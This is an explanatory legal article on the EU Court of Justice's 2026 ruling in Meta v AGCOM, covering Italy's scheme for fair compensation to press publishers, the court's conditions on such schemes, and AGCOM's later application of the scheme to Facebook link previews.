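# The EU Court of Justice ruling on Italy's rules for Meta's payments to news publishers

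## What the court decided and the law behind the dispute

*Meta Platforms Ireland v AGCOM* (Case C-797/23) was a dispute over payment for online news between Meta, which runs Facebook, and AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, gave its judgment on 12 May 2026 (*CJEU Case C‑797/23 / Judgment*, 2026). Its Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges for important cases, held that a member state may give press publishers a right to fair payment for letting online service providers (legally "information society service providers", such as Facebook and search engines) use their articles. A member state may also require those providers to negotiate and hand over data, and may empower a regulator to set an amount if talks fail. These measures are allowed only if publishers remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free, providers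 have to pay only when they use the articles, and the duties and fines are proportionate. According to Di Giorgi's *Meta v. AGCOM* (2026), an account by an author at the regulator, this was the Court's first interpretation of the EU's press publishers' right.

Much of the early press coverage described a different case. L'Indipendente's *La Corte di Giustizia dà ragione all'Italia* (2026) reported that Meta would have to pay newspapers, and traced the dispute to a July 2025 AGCOM decision requiring Facebook to compensate GEDI, the publisher of *La Repubblica*. The Next Web's *Meta loses Italian publisher pay case at EU's top court* reported that Meta had failed to overturn an order to compensate publishers. The full headline of heise's *ECJ ruling on ancillary copyright* said that Meta "must pay for press content in Italy".

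Meta had asked the Italian court to annul AGCOM's Resolution 3/23/CONS of 19 January 2023, which sets general rules for calculating compensation and awards no sum to anyone. The case could not have been about AGCOM's GEDI determination, because the Italian court's questions reached Luxembourg on 21 December 2023, more than eighteen months before AGCOM adopted that determination on 10 July 2025. Maciej Szpunar (2025), in *Conclusioni dell'avvocato generale*, the independent opinion that precedes many of the Court's judgments, described the Italian proceedings as an abstract review of the rules' legality, with no concrete application at issue. The two matters may have been confused because Szpunar delivered his opinion on the same day AGCOM adopted the GEDI determination.

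The EU court told the Italian court how to read EU law and left it to decide Meta's challenge. It did not order anyone to pay or decide who had won. On the day of the judgment, the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati (2026) warned in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* that it might be wrong to call the ruling a victory for the media over "BigTech", because the Court had approved the Italian model only with caveats. Meta still lost something, because the opposite answer would have prevented the Italian court from letting the rules stand.

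### The press publishers' right

The rights at the centre of the case come from Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A directive is an EU law that each member state must carry over into its own legislation. Article 15 gives press publishers exclusive rights to authorise or prohibit two online uses of their publications by online service providers: copying them and making them available to the public. Because the rights are exclusive, publishers can forbid these uses until they consent, rather than only claim payment afterwards. Lawyers call these "related rights" because they exist alongside copyright. They reward the publisher's organisation and investment, while the journalist's authorship is protected separately.

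To hold the right, a publisher must be established in a member state and have its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the Union. News agencies qualify when they publish press publications. Protected material includes daily newspapers, magazines (including subscription magazines) and news websites, along with the photographs and videos they contain. It does not include scientific journals or blogs that are not under a publisher's editorial control.

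A publisher can invoke the right only against online service providers, and several kinds of use escape it altogether:

- private or non-commercial uses by individual users, such as a reader sharing an article with friends;
- hyperlinks;
- individual words and very short extracts;
- the bare facts that an article reports.

The ordinary copyright exceptions also apply, including the one for quotation in criticism or review. The directive sets no word limit for a "very short extract". The only guidance, in its preamble, is that the exclusion for such extracts should not be read so broadly that the right loses its effect.

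Protection lasts two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication. An article published on 12 May 2026 is protected until the end of 2028. Article 15 does not protect anything first published before 6 June 2019. The term is very short compared with other related rights, which generally last fifty years, as Szpunar observed. Journalists and photographers keep their own rights in what they contributed, and member states must ensure that authors receive an appropriate share of what publishers earn from online service providers.

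The EU legislature explained in the directive's preamble that it created this right in 2019 because news aggregators and media monitoring services had built businesses partly on reusing press publications, while publishers struggled to license that reuse and recover their costs. Without rights of their own, publishers found licensing and enforcement "complex and inefficient". The legislature considered this a public problem as well as a commercial one, because it regarded a free and pluralist press as essential to democratic debate.

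Szpunar described platforms' economic effects on publishers as mixed. Platforms take readers from publishers when a headline and summary satisfy someone who would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site, but they also bring publishers new readers. Small local titles tend to gain from this, while the big papers lose more from substitution. Many people now reach news only through platforms, so publishers can hardly do without them, although Szpunar thought platforms did not need news in the same way. Publishers therefore gain little from the right to forbid platforms from using their work.

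National experience before 2019 supported this. Germany introduced its own publishers' right in 2013 but did not notify the European Commission of the rules, and that omission brought them before the EU court in the 2019 *VG Media* case. In Spain, the operator of the largest search engine stopped including Spanish publishers' publications in its aggregation service. Critics compared the EU's version of the right to the emperor's new clothes. Szpunar extended the comparison, describing measures like Italy's as an attempt to dress the emperor in real clothes.

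### What Italy added

Italy implemented Article 15 through Legislative Decree 177 of 8 November 2021, which inserted Article 43-bis into its 1941 copyright law. The new article grants the same exclusive rights as the directive and expressly includes media monitoring and press review companies among the businesses that need permission. It also specifies some details that the directive leaves open. The Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo, recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2019/790* (2021), the draft of the decree, defined a very short extract as any portion that does not remove the need to read the whole article, and set the authors' share of the compensation at between 2% and 5%.

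The main departure is in paragraph 8, which requires online service providers to pay publishers "fair compensation" (*equo compenso*) for using their publications online and requires AGCOM to set the criteria for calculating it. The statute lists some of the factors: how often people consult the article online, how long the publisher has been in business, its importance in the market, how many journalists it employs, what each side has spent on technology, and what each side gains in visibility and advertising revenue. The decree's other additions concern the bargaining between the two sides.

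| Matter | Rule in Article 43-bis |
|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties negotiate with AGCOM's criteria in view |
| Visibility | During talks, providers may not limit a publisher's visibility in search results |
| Data | On request, providers give the publisher or AGCOM the data needed to work out the compensation |
| Failed talks | After thirty days without agreement on the amount, either side may ask AGCOM to determine it |
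| Courts | If the parties still sign no contract, either may go to the ordinary courts |

Only one of these rules carries a fine. A provider that does not supply the data within thirty days of a request can be fined up to 1% of its turnover in the last financial year, but this fine does not apply to a refusal to pay. The statute does not specify whether the 1% is based on Italian or worldwide turnover. According to Szpunar's summary, the AGCOM regulation uses turnover on the national market.

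Meta and AGCOM disagreed about how far the scheme compels anyone. Meta read Article 43-bis as creating a right to remuneration on top of the exclusive right, with a regulator that could impose the price. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 3/23/CONS* (2023), the resolution Meta challenged, presents compensation as primarily a matter for free negotiation, with optional recourse to the regulator. AGCOM later went further and told Italy's highest administrative court that its regulation contained no duty to negotiate, and that the compensation figure it sets bound neither the parties nor the courts. Di Giorgi likewise treats the figure as a non-binding technical benchmark. Yet the EU court, in its answer, described the Italian legislation as imposing an "obligation to enter into negotiations". Szpunar noted that the participants disagreed deeply about what the Italian provisions meant, which the EU court had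 no power to settle.

### How the case reached the EU court

The limit comes from the preliminary ruling procedure, in which a national court can pause its case to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law means. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), explains that the national court then decides the dispute in line with the answer, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue. Italian judges still decide what Italian law means, but they must read it in conformity with EU law as far as its wording allows.

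Article 43-bis gave the regulator, AGCOM, sixty days to write its criteria, but AGCOM began late. It opened a public consultation in June 2022 and heard from publishers, journalists, Google, Meta and others that September. It adopted the regulation on 19 January 2023, and the regulation took effect on 24 February.

Meta Platforms Ireland, the Dublin company that provides Facebook in Europe, asked the Regional Administrative Court for Lazio (the Lazio court) to annul it. The Italian newspaper publishers' federation, FIEG, joined the case on AGCOM's side. An order by Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State or Consiglio di Stato (2024), sets out Meta's grounds. Meta argued that the Italian rules went beyond Article 15 and infringed its freedom to do business. It invoked the country-of-origin principle, under which an online service is subject mainly to the law of the state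 where it is established, in Meta's case Ireland. It also complained that Italy had not notified the rules to the Commission, the same kind of omission that had caused legal trouble for Germany.

On 12 December 2023, in judgment 18790/2023, the Lazio court rejected the country-of-origin and notification arguments and referred the remaining issues to the EU Court of Justice. It asked whether Article 15 ruled out compensation in addition to the exclusive rights; the duties to negotiate, disclose data and preserve visibility; and AGCOM's powers to set criteria, fix amounts and impose penalties. It also asked whether these measures were compatible with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Lazio court suspended the AGCOM regulation until the EU court had replied and the case came back for a hearing, but Article 43-bis itself stayed in force.

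The suspension lasted about three months. AGCOM appealed, arguing that the Lazio court had not identified any serious and irreparable harm to Meta. By then the regulator had received eight applications to determine compensation, four against media monitoring and press review firms and four against online service providers. Meta cited the risk of a 1% fine for every unanswered data request, the cost of building a system to answer them, and the burden of defending itself in many proceedings at once.

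The Council of State sided with AGCOM in an order decided on 7 March 2024 and published on 11 March. It considered the harm Meta feared hypothetical and at most a financial loss that could be compensated. Any harm would result from AGCOM's later actions in particular cases, which Meta could challenge at the time. The order is number 894/2024; 1135/2024, which also appears on it, is the appeal number. The judges did not rule on whether the regulation was lawful, but the order left AGCOM free to apply it while the EU case was pending. AGCOM could therefore make the GEDI determination ten months before the judgment.

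Italy, Belgium, Denmark, France, the European Commission, Meta and FIEG filed written observations with the Court in Luxembourg. At the hearing on 10 February 2025, the judges also heard from Poland, GEDI and SIAE, the Italian society of authors and publishers. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 10 July 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025). Such opinions do not bind the judges. Szpunar advised them to accept the Italian model on conditions, including that it must not restrict the parties' freedom of contract in a binding way.

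In its ruling of 12 May 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union kept most of that proposed answer but replaced the condition about contractual freedom with one about proportionality. Meta had tried to revive the country-of-origin and notification arguments that the Lazio court had rejected, but the Court confined its analysis to Article 15 and the Charter. Belgium had doubted whether the Charter applied to measures that went beyond the directive. The Court answered that Italy had adopted Article 43-bis to implement the directive, and that a state implementing EU law must respect the Charter. The Lazio court had also cited Article 109, a treaty article on state aid, as if it concerned free competition, and the Court did not address that part of the question. The Lazio court still had to check whether Article 43-bis and the AGCOM regulation, read as Italian law, met the conditions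 in the answer.

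## The conditions a national payment scheme must meet

The Court of Justice of the European Union framed its answer so that it fits any national law that makes platforms pay for news. A judge can work through the conditions as four questions:

1. Does the provider pay in return for the publisher's permission to use its articles?
2. Can the publisher still refuse permission, or give it for free?
3. Does a provider owe nothing if it neither uses the articles nor intends to?
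4. Are the added duties on providers, and any fines, proportionate?

A national law must meet all four conditions. If its wording can be read in several ways, national judges must prefer a reading that meets them, so a law fails only if no possible reading does. The conditions on payment, refusal and use follow from the nature of the press publishers' right, while the proportionality condition comes mostly from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

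### Payment in return for permission

The Court first found that member states have discretion over how to put the publishers' rights into effect, but not over the substance of those rights, according to the *Monthly Case Law Digest May 2026* (2026) from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts. National rules must leave the nature and scope of the rights unchanged and fit the directive's aims, which are a high level of protection and a fair, well-functioning market for copyright. For Article 15 in particular, the aims include easier licensing and a chance for publishers to recover what they invest.

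A state can neither give publishers less than Article 15 does nor add a further right of its own, a rule lawyers call full harmonisation of the rights. It may write detailed rules on how publishers exercise the right because, according to Rosati's report on the judgment, Article 15 does not address them.

Under paragraph 62 of the judgment, which Rosati quotes, a state may not replace the exclusive right with "a mere right to compensation" that lets publishers collect money for online uses but not prohibit them. A law that let platforms reproduce any article as long as they later paid a tariff would therefore fail, however generous the tariff. Advocate General Szpunar had relied on settled case law to make the same point, that a state cannot take away the power to consent, even in exchange for money. It can adjust how consent works, for instance through collective management of rights or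 a rebuttable presumption of consent.

Meta argued that Italy had broken this rule by creating a separate claim to be paid. Paragraph 8 of the Italian text gives that objection some support, because it says that providers owe fair compensation for online use but doesn't mention permission. Szpunar thought the Lazio court seemed to share Meta's reading. The Italian government replied that fair compensation was only the price the two sides negotiate.

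Szpunar conceded that *equo compenso* was a poor choice of words, because it suggests a claim to payment without any power to refuse permission. He cited scholars who trace the phrase to the compensation that rightholders receive when people make private copies. The 2019 directive uses "fair compensation" in a similar sense in the article after the one on the press publishers' right. But Szpunar read paragraph 8 with the rest of Article 43-bis, which seemed to require the publisher's prior permission, given after negotiations that were assisted but free. Nothing seemed to stop a publisher from refusing. On that reading, the Italian legislature meant only that the price of permission should be fair.

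The EU court handled the objection by rewording the question. *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy. The CJEU judgment in Meta C-797/23*, an analysis on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, points out that the judges asked about payment in return for authorisation instead of payment on top of the exclusive rights. The Court approved a scheme in which payment is the price of permission, which is how the Italian government described its own law. The Lazio court still had to decide whether Article 43-bis is such a scheme. If that court had concluded that Meta's reading was the only possible one, the EU judgment would have required it to rule for Meta on this point.

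Publishers must also remain free to license their work without charge, in which case the platform owes them nothing. Under the directive's preamble, none of its provisions should prevent rightholders from authorising free use. Szpunar thought this freedom was inherent in an exclusive right, which does not include an inalienable right to payment. A national law that barred publishers from waiving payment would therefore fail too. Small local papers that gain readers from platforms may well want to license their work for free.

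This freedom can harm publishers, because a platform they depend on can pressure them into granting a free licence. The Court addresses that pressure by allowing states to place certain duties on providers.

### No use, no payment

*Should Facebook pay newspapers*, by the Italian law firm Canella Camaiora, reports Meta's warning that the Italian system could turn the publisher's right into "a kind of news tax". The condition about use addresses part of that concern, because Article 15 does not guarantee publishers any money from a provider that neither uses their articles nor intends to. A state could not, for example, claim to be implementing Article 15 if it imposed a charge on every platform's turnover regardless of what the platform displayed.

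A state can require a company to open negotiations while it is still planning a news service, because the company needs publishers' permission before it launches. Advocate General Szpunar considered this natural because, if publishers hold an exclusive right over a use, somebody has to negotiate the terms of their permission. He added that national law could not force a provider to negotiate over uses it did not plan or to use articles it did not want.

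Rosati reads the judgment as applying this limit to the other duties as well as to payment. On this reading, a provider that does not use a publisher's articles need not supply data or preserve the publisher's visibility. The Court did not decide whether Facebook itself uses the articles that its members post.

Italy forbids a provider to limit a publisher's visibility in search results during negotiations. Szpunar saw this ban purely as protection against abuse by a dominant provider, which might otherwise hide articles to pressure the publisher or to conceal what the articles were worth to the provider. He gave two reasons for not reading the ban as a duty to carry news, though it could look like one. If a publisher's articles already appear in the results, one can presume that the provider is using them. And the ban applies only once negotiations have started.

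Wolters Kluwer notes that the Court's rule on non-use does not address a tactic platforms might use, which is to stop showing publishers' articles until they accept a free or very cheap licence. Spain's publishers had faced a similar tactic before 2019. Under the Court's test, a platform that really stops showing news owes nothing, even if it does so to avoid paying.

The Court probably could not have closed this gap through Article 15, because an exclusive right lets its owner control how others use a work but does not oblige anyone to use it. Competition law may help where a dominant company abuses its position. In France, according to Wolters Kluwer, the competition authority had to intervene to make Google negotiate in good faith without affecting publishers' visibility.

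### Why states may add duties and a regulator

Meta argued more broadly against any public role in these negotiations. Article 15 takes its two rights from the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which already gave them to holders of other related rights. Meta concluded that publishers' rights must work the same way, with the owner and the user bargaining freely.

Szpunar was not persuaded that Article 15 simply gives publishers the same rights that the 2001 directive gives other rightholders. If the EU legislature had wanted that, he reasoned, it could have added publishers to the 2001 directive's lists of rightholders and adjusted the term of protection. Instead, it wrote a separate article for a much narrower right. The preamble to the directive containing Article 15 supports Meta's position, since it says the publishers' rights should have the same scope as the 2001 rights, but Szpunar thought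 the limits written into Article 15 contradicted this.

Szpunar inferred that the legislature intended the right to keep articles in use while giving publishers a fair share of what providers earned from them. Simply letting publishers block unpaid use might have hurt them more than the platforms. In his view, states therefore needed wide discretion, including the power to go beyond the measures that usually accompany copyright.

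According to ACA-Europe's summary, the Court based its reasoning about the added duties on the fact that only providers hold the data that show what the online use of articles is worth. The Court's press release gives the example of revenues that the use generates or that the provider expects from it. Publishers without those figures are in a weaker position when they negotiate a price. A duty to disclose the figures corrects part of that weakness. The visibility rule addresses another part by preventing a provider from using its control over search results as leverage.

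These duties help publishers decide freely whether to give permission and at what price. The Court could therefore treat them as strengthening the exclusive right, whereas Meta saw them as adding to it. The Court's argument is sound for duties that help publishers negotiate, but it would not support a state's demand for data that has no bearing on the price of the articles.

Meta also objected to AGCOM's powers, and the Lazio court had its own doubts about them. According to ACA-Europe's summary, the Court of Justice answered that providers and publishers remain free not to enter into a contract, even though AGCOM can set the remuneration. Supervision and fines do not conflict with Article 15 as long as they are proportionate.

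Szpunar also gave an economic reason for involving a regulator. The publishers' right is new, so its market value is still unclear, and supply and demand cannot settle the price when the largest providers hold a near-monopoly and publishers depend on them. A figure from AGCOM can help under those conditions. He thought it compatible with the exclusive right because the parties could ignore it, agree on a different amount or decline to make a deal.

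The Court expressly permits a duty to enter into negotiations, but it leaves the parties free to end them without an agreement. Wolters Kluwer goes a little too far in concluding from this freedom that there is no general obligation to bargain.

Szpunar saw a different danger in the final stage of the Italian procedure, when either side may go to the ordinary courts. The Italian government said that such an action served only to establish an abuse of economic dependence, but the statute mentions this as only one possible action. Szpunar warned that a court could not force a publisher to sign a contract and license its articles, because this would destroy the publisher's right to refuse.

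Meta's remaining objection under Article 15 was that Italy had departed so far from the directive, and from other states' laws, that publishers' rights would become fragmented across the single market. Szpunar replied that copyright licensing is already largely national, since rightholders usually grant licences for one country at a time and collecting societies work within national systems, while harmonisation concerns the content of the rights. He also noted that Belgium, France and Spain had gone beyond merely stating the exclusive rights. Platforms would still bear the cost of following different bargaining rules in each country, but his reply shows that EU copyright law has long tolerated that kind of cost.

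### Weighing the freedom to conduct a business

Even a scheme that respects Article 15 can interfere too much with providers' rights. Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. According to the Court of Justice, this includes freedom of contract, which covers the freedom to choose whom to deal with and to set a price. An obligation to conclude a contract would substantially limit that freedom.

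Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business only "in accordance with EU law and national laws and practices", a qualification that the Charter does not attach to most other freedoms in the same part. The Court of Justice therefore allows public authorities to intervene in a broad range of ways in the public interest. In the Meta ruling, it relied on *Sky Österreich*, a 2013 judgment about requiring broadcasters with exclusive rights to an event to give competitors access to short news extracts from it.

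According to ACA-Europe, the Court found that fair compensation freely determined by the parties does not limit a provider's freedom. The Court found that the duties to supply data and preserve visibility do limit it, as do AGCOM's related powers. The Court's press release also includes the duty to negotiate among the limitations, but the list in paragraph 90 of the judgment does not. A cautious national legislature would justify all three duties.

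Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the test for such limitations. The findings below draw on the published paragraphs of the Court of Justice's judgment and on ACA-Europe's summary.

| What the Charter requires | What the Court found |
|---|---|
| A basis in law | Italy's 1941 copyright law contains the limitations |
| Respect for the essence of the freedom | Providers only lose some ability to assert their interests within a contractual relationship |
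| A recognised objective | The measures support a fair copyright market and help publishers recover their investments |
| Suitability | The Italian legislation is appropriate for achieving its objective |
| Necessity | It is not obvious that a less restrictive measure would work as well |
| A fair balance between rights | The duty to supply data appears proportionate |

The finding on necessity is lenient towards the state, since the Court did not require Italy to prove that every less restrictive measure would fail. A provider that challenges a similar law will probably have to name a less restrictive measure and explain why it would be just as effective.

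Finally, the Court of Justice of the European Union weighed the freedom to conduct a business against two other Charter rights: intellectual property (Article 17(2)), which covers the publishers' exclusive right, and the freedom and pluralism of the media (Article 11(2)). The Court gave media freedom particular weight because Article 11 is an essential foundation of a democratic society and reflects the values on which the EU rests. This helps explain why the publishers' side prevailed. In an ordinary price dispute, a company could invoke only its property or commercial interests, but here the public also had a stake in the publishers' survival.

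According to ACA-Europe, three features of the duty to provide data supported its proportionality. The information required appeared limited to what was necessary to determine the price. Publishers had to keep commercial, industrial and financial information confidential. The fine took account of the provider's financial capacity, so it did not impose a manifestly unreasonable burden. A state that copied the Italian duty without the confidentiality rule, or set a fixed fine that could ruin a small provider, would have a weaker case that its scheme was proportionate.

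These findings concern the legislation in general, and the Court left national judges to verify them. Even if a scheme is proportionate overall, a provider could still rely on the condition that duties and penalties must be proportionate if AGCOM asked for data with no bearing on compensation or imposed the maximum fine for a trivial delay.

Szpunar had reached the same result with less analysis. He thought a limitation in the general interest would breach Article 16 only in exceptional cases, when it was manifestly disproportionate or deprived the freedom of its substance. In his view, Italy's measures did not breach the article as long as they did not force anyone to do business on fixed terms.

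Szpunar also answered an argument about free competition, which Meta and the Lazio court had treated as part of the freedom to conduct a business. Platforms supply publishers with online communication services but also compete with them for audiences and advertising. This double role makes dominant platforms particularly likely to abuse their position, so he thought measures to strengthen publishers' bargaining power promoted competition.

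### Where the Court departed from the Advocate General

The Court adopted Szpunar's conditions on refusal, free licences and use almost unchanged, but replaced his ban on binding limits to contractual freedom with a proportionality requirement. It also used stronger wording for the regulator's role. Szpunar's proposed answer allowed a public authority to "propose" criteria or an amount, whereas the Court wrote that the authority may "determine" the amount if the parties do not agree.

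A government that wanted to impose a binding price could cite this change to argue that the Court has dropped the explicit protection of contractual freedom and now asks only whether the price-setting power is proportionate.

The Court's reasoning gives that argument little support. The judges found that compensation did not limit the freedom to conduct a business because they understood it as a sum that the parties freely determine. They accepted AGCOM's role in setting an amount but noted that both sides remained free not to sign. A scheme that bound providers to the regulator's price would lack both features, so the ruling on Italy would not cover it. A state might still be able to show separately that such a scheme was proportionate, although Szpunar's wording would have ruled it out.

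Szpunar gave his own view of when a social network uses news, but the Court did not address the question. Wolters Kluwer accept that the abstract nature of the Italian case could justify the Court's silence, but consider it a missed opportunity.

### A landmark or a conditional approval

Publishers' groups welcomed the ruling. *European Press Publishers Welcome Landmark EU Court Judgment* (2026), a joint statement by the magazine and newspaper publishers' associations EMMA, ENPA and News Media Europe, called the decision "pivotal" and said it confirmed that robust national laws on fair compensation were fully in line with EU law. In the European Publishers Council's *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026), the council's chairman, Christian Van Thillo, said the ruling recognised the economic reality that publishers cannot negotiate on equal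 terms with dominant platforms without transparency.

Van Thillo's point is sound, because unequal access to information was central to the Court's reasoning. But the European Publishers Council also said the Court had agreed with AGCOM that Meta should compensate publishers for using snippets of their articles. The Court did not rule on what Meta owes, and some snippets may be very short extracts, which the publishers' right does not cover. The joint statement's claim of full compliance also overstates the ruling, because the Court's answer was conditional.

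Di Giorgi of AGCOM, the Italian regulator, called the judgment an important endorsement of the Italian model, but also set out the conditions on refusal, free licences and use. He thought AGCOM's involvement gave publishers more bargaining power while keeping the negotiations under private law.

Rosati was more cautious. Asked whether Italy could now consider its approach safe, she answered "not necessarily". The Court had not found the Italian model incompatible with EU law in itself, but she thought it would be reckless to overlook the qualifications about exclusive rights and use. Italian judges still had to determine whether they could interpret Article 43-bis in a way that respected both. She also expected litigation in several member states over whether a platform that displays articles uploaded by users is itself using those articles.

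Of her two qualifications, the one about the nature of the right is the smaller threat to Italy. The statute was fairly easy to defend on that point because Szpunar had already shown how a court could reconcile the troublesome wording of paragraph 8 with the rest. The requirement of use is more likely to cause trouble later, in individual claims. Even if the law is valid, AGCOM could apply it to a provider that has not used the publisher's articles in the legal sense, and that decision would be open to challenge.

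### The Lazio court's judgment of October 2026

The Lazio court dismissed Meta's challenge in a judgment that was public by 9 October 2026. That day, the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Editoria* that Andrea Riffeser Monti, president of the newspaper publishers' federation FIEG, had welcomed the decision. He said it confirmed that the AGCOM regulation was fully lawful, and he hoped to see the regulation applied in full.

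Only FIEG has described the court's reasoning, and only in outline. il Giornale's *Fieg* (2026) and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor relied on the same FIEG statement, so they do not corroborate each other. According to FIEG, the judges found that the Italian rules complied with both EU law and the Italian constitution. The constitutional finding addresses a request in Meta's original application that the court refer the matter to Italy's Constitutional Court if Meta's other arguments failed.

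The two public reactions show that AGCOM won, but not the legal reasoning behind the judgment. FIEG, which had sided with AGCOM in the case, did not explain in its statement how the judges answered the four questions. AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio welcomed the judgment and said that journalists' work deserved payment, as Borsa Italiana's *Editoria* reported.

The EU ruling limits what the Lazio judges can have decided. They could lawfully uphold the regulation only by accepting that publishers may refuse permission or give it for free, and that providers owe nothing unless they use the publishers' content. In 2023, the same court had seemed to share Meta's view that Article 43-bis created an additional right to payment. It must either have abandoned that view or found that the statute's wording allowed a reading compatible with EU law. A platform facing a claim could rely on the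 same limits in its defence, so it would want to know exactly which reading the judges adopted.

The October reports do not mention an appeal, though Meta could take the case to the Council of State. Even if it does not, it can still challenge AGCOM's later decisions in particular cases, because the dismissal concerns only the general rules.

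## Deciding which uses of news need a licence

A publisher and a platform need to know which articles, posts and services a price covers before they can sensibly discuss it. AGCOM worked through this in the GEDI determination, *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025), by asking which of GEDI's titles are press publications, which of Meta's services display them in a form that needs permission, and whether Meta itself is using them. The decision predates the EU court's condition about use, so some of AGCOM's answers need checking against that condition.

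### Which titles count

Article 43-bis defines a press publication as a collection mainly of journalistic writing, which may also include photographs and video. It must appear under a single title, be published periodically or updated regularly, inform the public about news "or other topics", and be under the editorial control of a publisher or news agency.

Meta and GEDI disagreed in the summer of 2023 over which titles qualified. GEDI listed 48 web domains in June, Meta objected to some of them in July, and GEDI submitted a new list of 25 publications in August. A year later, GEDI expanded the list to 33 by adding titles it had sold after the end of 2022, for which it claimed compensation up to the sale.

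Meta wanted to leave out radio stations' websites and sites that mostly publish video, because they are not mainly text. It also read "other topics" to mean current affairs, which could have excluded many of GEDI's specialist titles. AGCOM rejected that reading. Both the directive and the Italian law expressly include special-interest magazines and exclude only periodicals with a scientific or academic purpose. GEDI's titles on food, health and technology therefore qualified. Only the magazine and news sections of the radio stations' sites qualified, because those sections are mainly text.

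Some magazines, such as the geopolitics review *Limes*, sell their full issues to subscribers as PDFs. Meta argued that nobody can share those articles on Facebook, so Facebook cannot be using them. AGCOM replied that the magazines' websites also carry some free articles, and it accepted the magazines as press publications. But Meta was disputing whether Facebook uses the articles, and its argument still seems right for those that appear only in the PDFs.

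AGCOM thought that GEDI could in principle have claimed for both 2021 and 2022, but GEDI's application included a price proposal only for 2022. The determination covers only that year, even though GEDI later supplied figures for both.

### Sorting four common items

Once a title qualifies, whether a use needs a licence depends on what appears on the platform and who put it there. Meta, AGCOM and Advocate General Szpunar would classify four common items as follows.

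| Item | Meta | AGCOM | Szpunar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare link | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| A link preview posted by a user | Usually a very short extract; otherwise it could count | Meta needs a licence | Meta needs a licence if Facebook itself proposes the post to other users |
| A publisher's own post | No payment, because the publisher is the one using it | No payment for the post itself, but payment once Facebook's ranking places it in users' feeds | No payment, even if Facebook redistributes it |
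| An Instagram reel | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme, because it is video | Did not discuss it |

The second and third rows matter most in practice. According to a study that Meta commissioned and filed with AGCOM, publishers themselves post the links that get 90% of news-link views on Facebook.

### From bare link to preview

A bare link needs no licence because Article 15 excludes hyperlinks. Meta also relied on *Svensson* (2014), in which the EU court held that linking to freely available works does not communicate them to a new public. Szpunar noted that the court treated certain links as communications to the public in *GS Media* (2016), and that Article 15 does not specify whether its exclusion covers those too. This could matter if a platform linked to pirated copies of articles.

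Facebook's software usually turns the address of an article into a link preview, with the headline, a picture, a description and the link itself. Meta accepted that this feature can amount to copying a work or communicating it to the public. Its two remaining defences were that most previews are only very short extracts and that somebody other than Meta is using the article.

A picture shown with a link or a short extract may need a separate licence. Canella Camaiora pointed out that an image is not free to use merely because it accompanies a link or a very short piece of text. A platform that has an agreement with the publisher may still need one with the photographer.

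### What makes an extract very short

Italy's test is whether an extract spares the reader from reading the full article, so it depends on the extract's effect, not its length. AGCOM describes the test as a case-by-case analysis of whether the extract can substitute for the article.

According to AGCOM, this approach prevailed over a fixed number of words in the debate over the definition. It draws support from recital 58 in the directive's preamble, which states that the exclusion should not be read too broadly and that even parts of press publications have gained economic importance.

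A word count would also handle some cases badly. A six-word headline naming the winner of an election may tell readers everything they wanted to know. If a long passage about a trial stops just before the verdict, readers have to open the article to learn it. Under a twenty-word limit, a platform could copy the headline freely but would need a licence for the passage. The Italian test gives the opposite results.

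But those results are hard to reconcile with the words "very short". A member state may not change the scope of the publishers' right, so a platform could argue that Italy has widened it by requiring a licence for six words, and a publisher could argue that Italy has narrowed it by exempting a long passage. Recital 58 supports the publisher on both points.

The Court settled neither of them. Its judgment sets no threshold in characters, lines or percentages, as Canella Camaiora observed, and the firm treats the risk that a preview replaces the article as one relevant factor, not a formula set by the Court. Judges will find little help in neighbouring areas of law either, since other related rights do not seem to have an exclusion for very short extracts, as Szpunar noted.

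AGCOM concluded that Facebook's previews go beyond very short extracts. They identify the newspaper and give the title and essential facts, so their structure resembles an article's. AGCOM thought that, with the help of pictures, they can give readers the whole story in its barest form.

This reasoning is slightly too broad, because Article 15 does not protect bare facts. Facebook is free to tell its users who won the election. A publisher has to show that the preview copies its text or pictures, and that the copied part, rather than the facts, makes reading the article unnecessary.

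GEDI based another argument on Meta's own advice to publishers. To discourage clickbait, Meta tells them to write accurate and informative headlines and descriptions, and not to attract clicks by withholding information. GEDI reasoned that posts written this way cannot be very short extracts. The advice does make a post more likely to substitute for the article, but an accurate headline can still leave out most of the story.

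### Survey evidence for a case-by-case question

AGCOM cited surveys of how Italians get their news as evidence that previews satisfy readers. About 30% of the population used social networks for news in 2015, and 36.5% did by the time of a 2018 report. In 2019 a quarter of Italians said they used Facebook for information. By 2024 social networks were the most common way to find news online, at 19.8%, while newspapers' own sites were fourth, at 7.6%. About half of social network users said they learned of news there first.

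AGCOM compared these figures with data on publishers' traffic. The monthly audience of general news sites and apps stayed around 38 million between 2020 and 2024, and the largest Italian publishers received no more than 5% of their traffic from Facebook. Since more people were finding news on platforms while visits to news sites barely grew, AGCOM inferred that people use platforms to read news as well as to reach news sites. It then held that previews on Facebook can make reading the full article unnecessary for the "average user".

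The inference is plausible for the population as a whole, but it does not settle the question that has to be answered for each extract under AGCOM's rules. Somebody who gets news on Facebook may be clicking through to articles or watching videos. The most relevant survey result comes from the EU's 2023 Eurobarometer poll, in which 33% of Italian answers described getting news on social media by reading "articles or posts" that appeared on one's page. Because that category combines articles and posts, it does not show how many people read the post and skip the article, which is what the dispute is about.

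The traffic figures are also ambiguous. A flat audience for news sites could reflect paywalls or a loss of interest in news, and AGCOM acknowledged that platforms had reduced the news they showed. Facebook's small share of publishers' traffic could mean that previews satisfy people, or that people see few previews.

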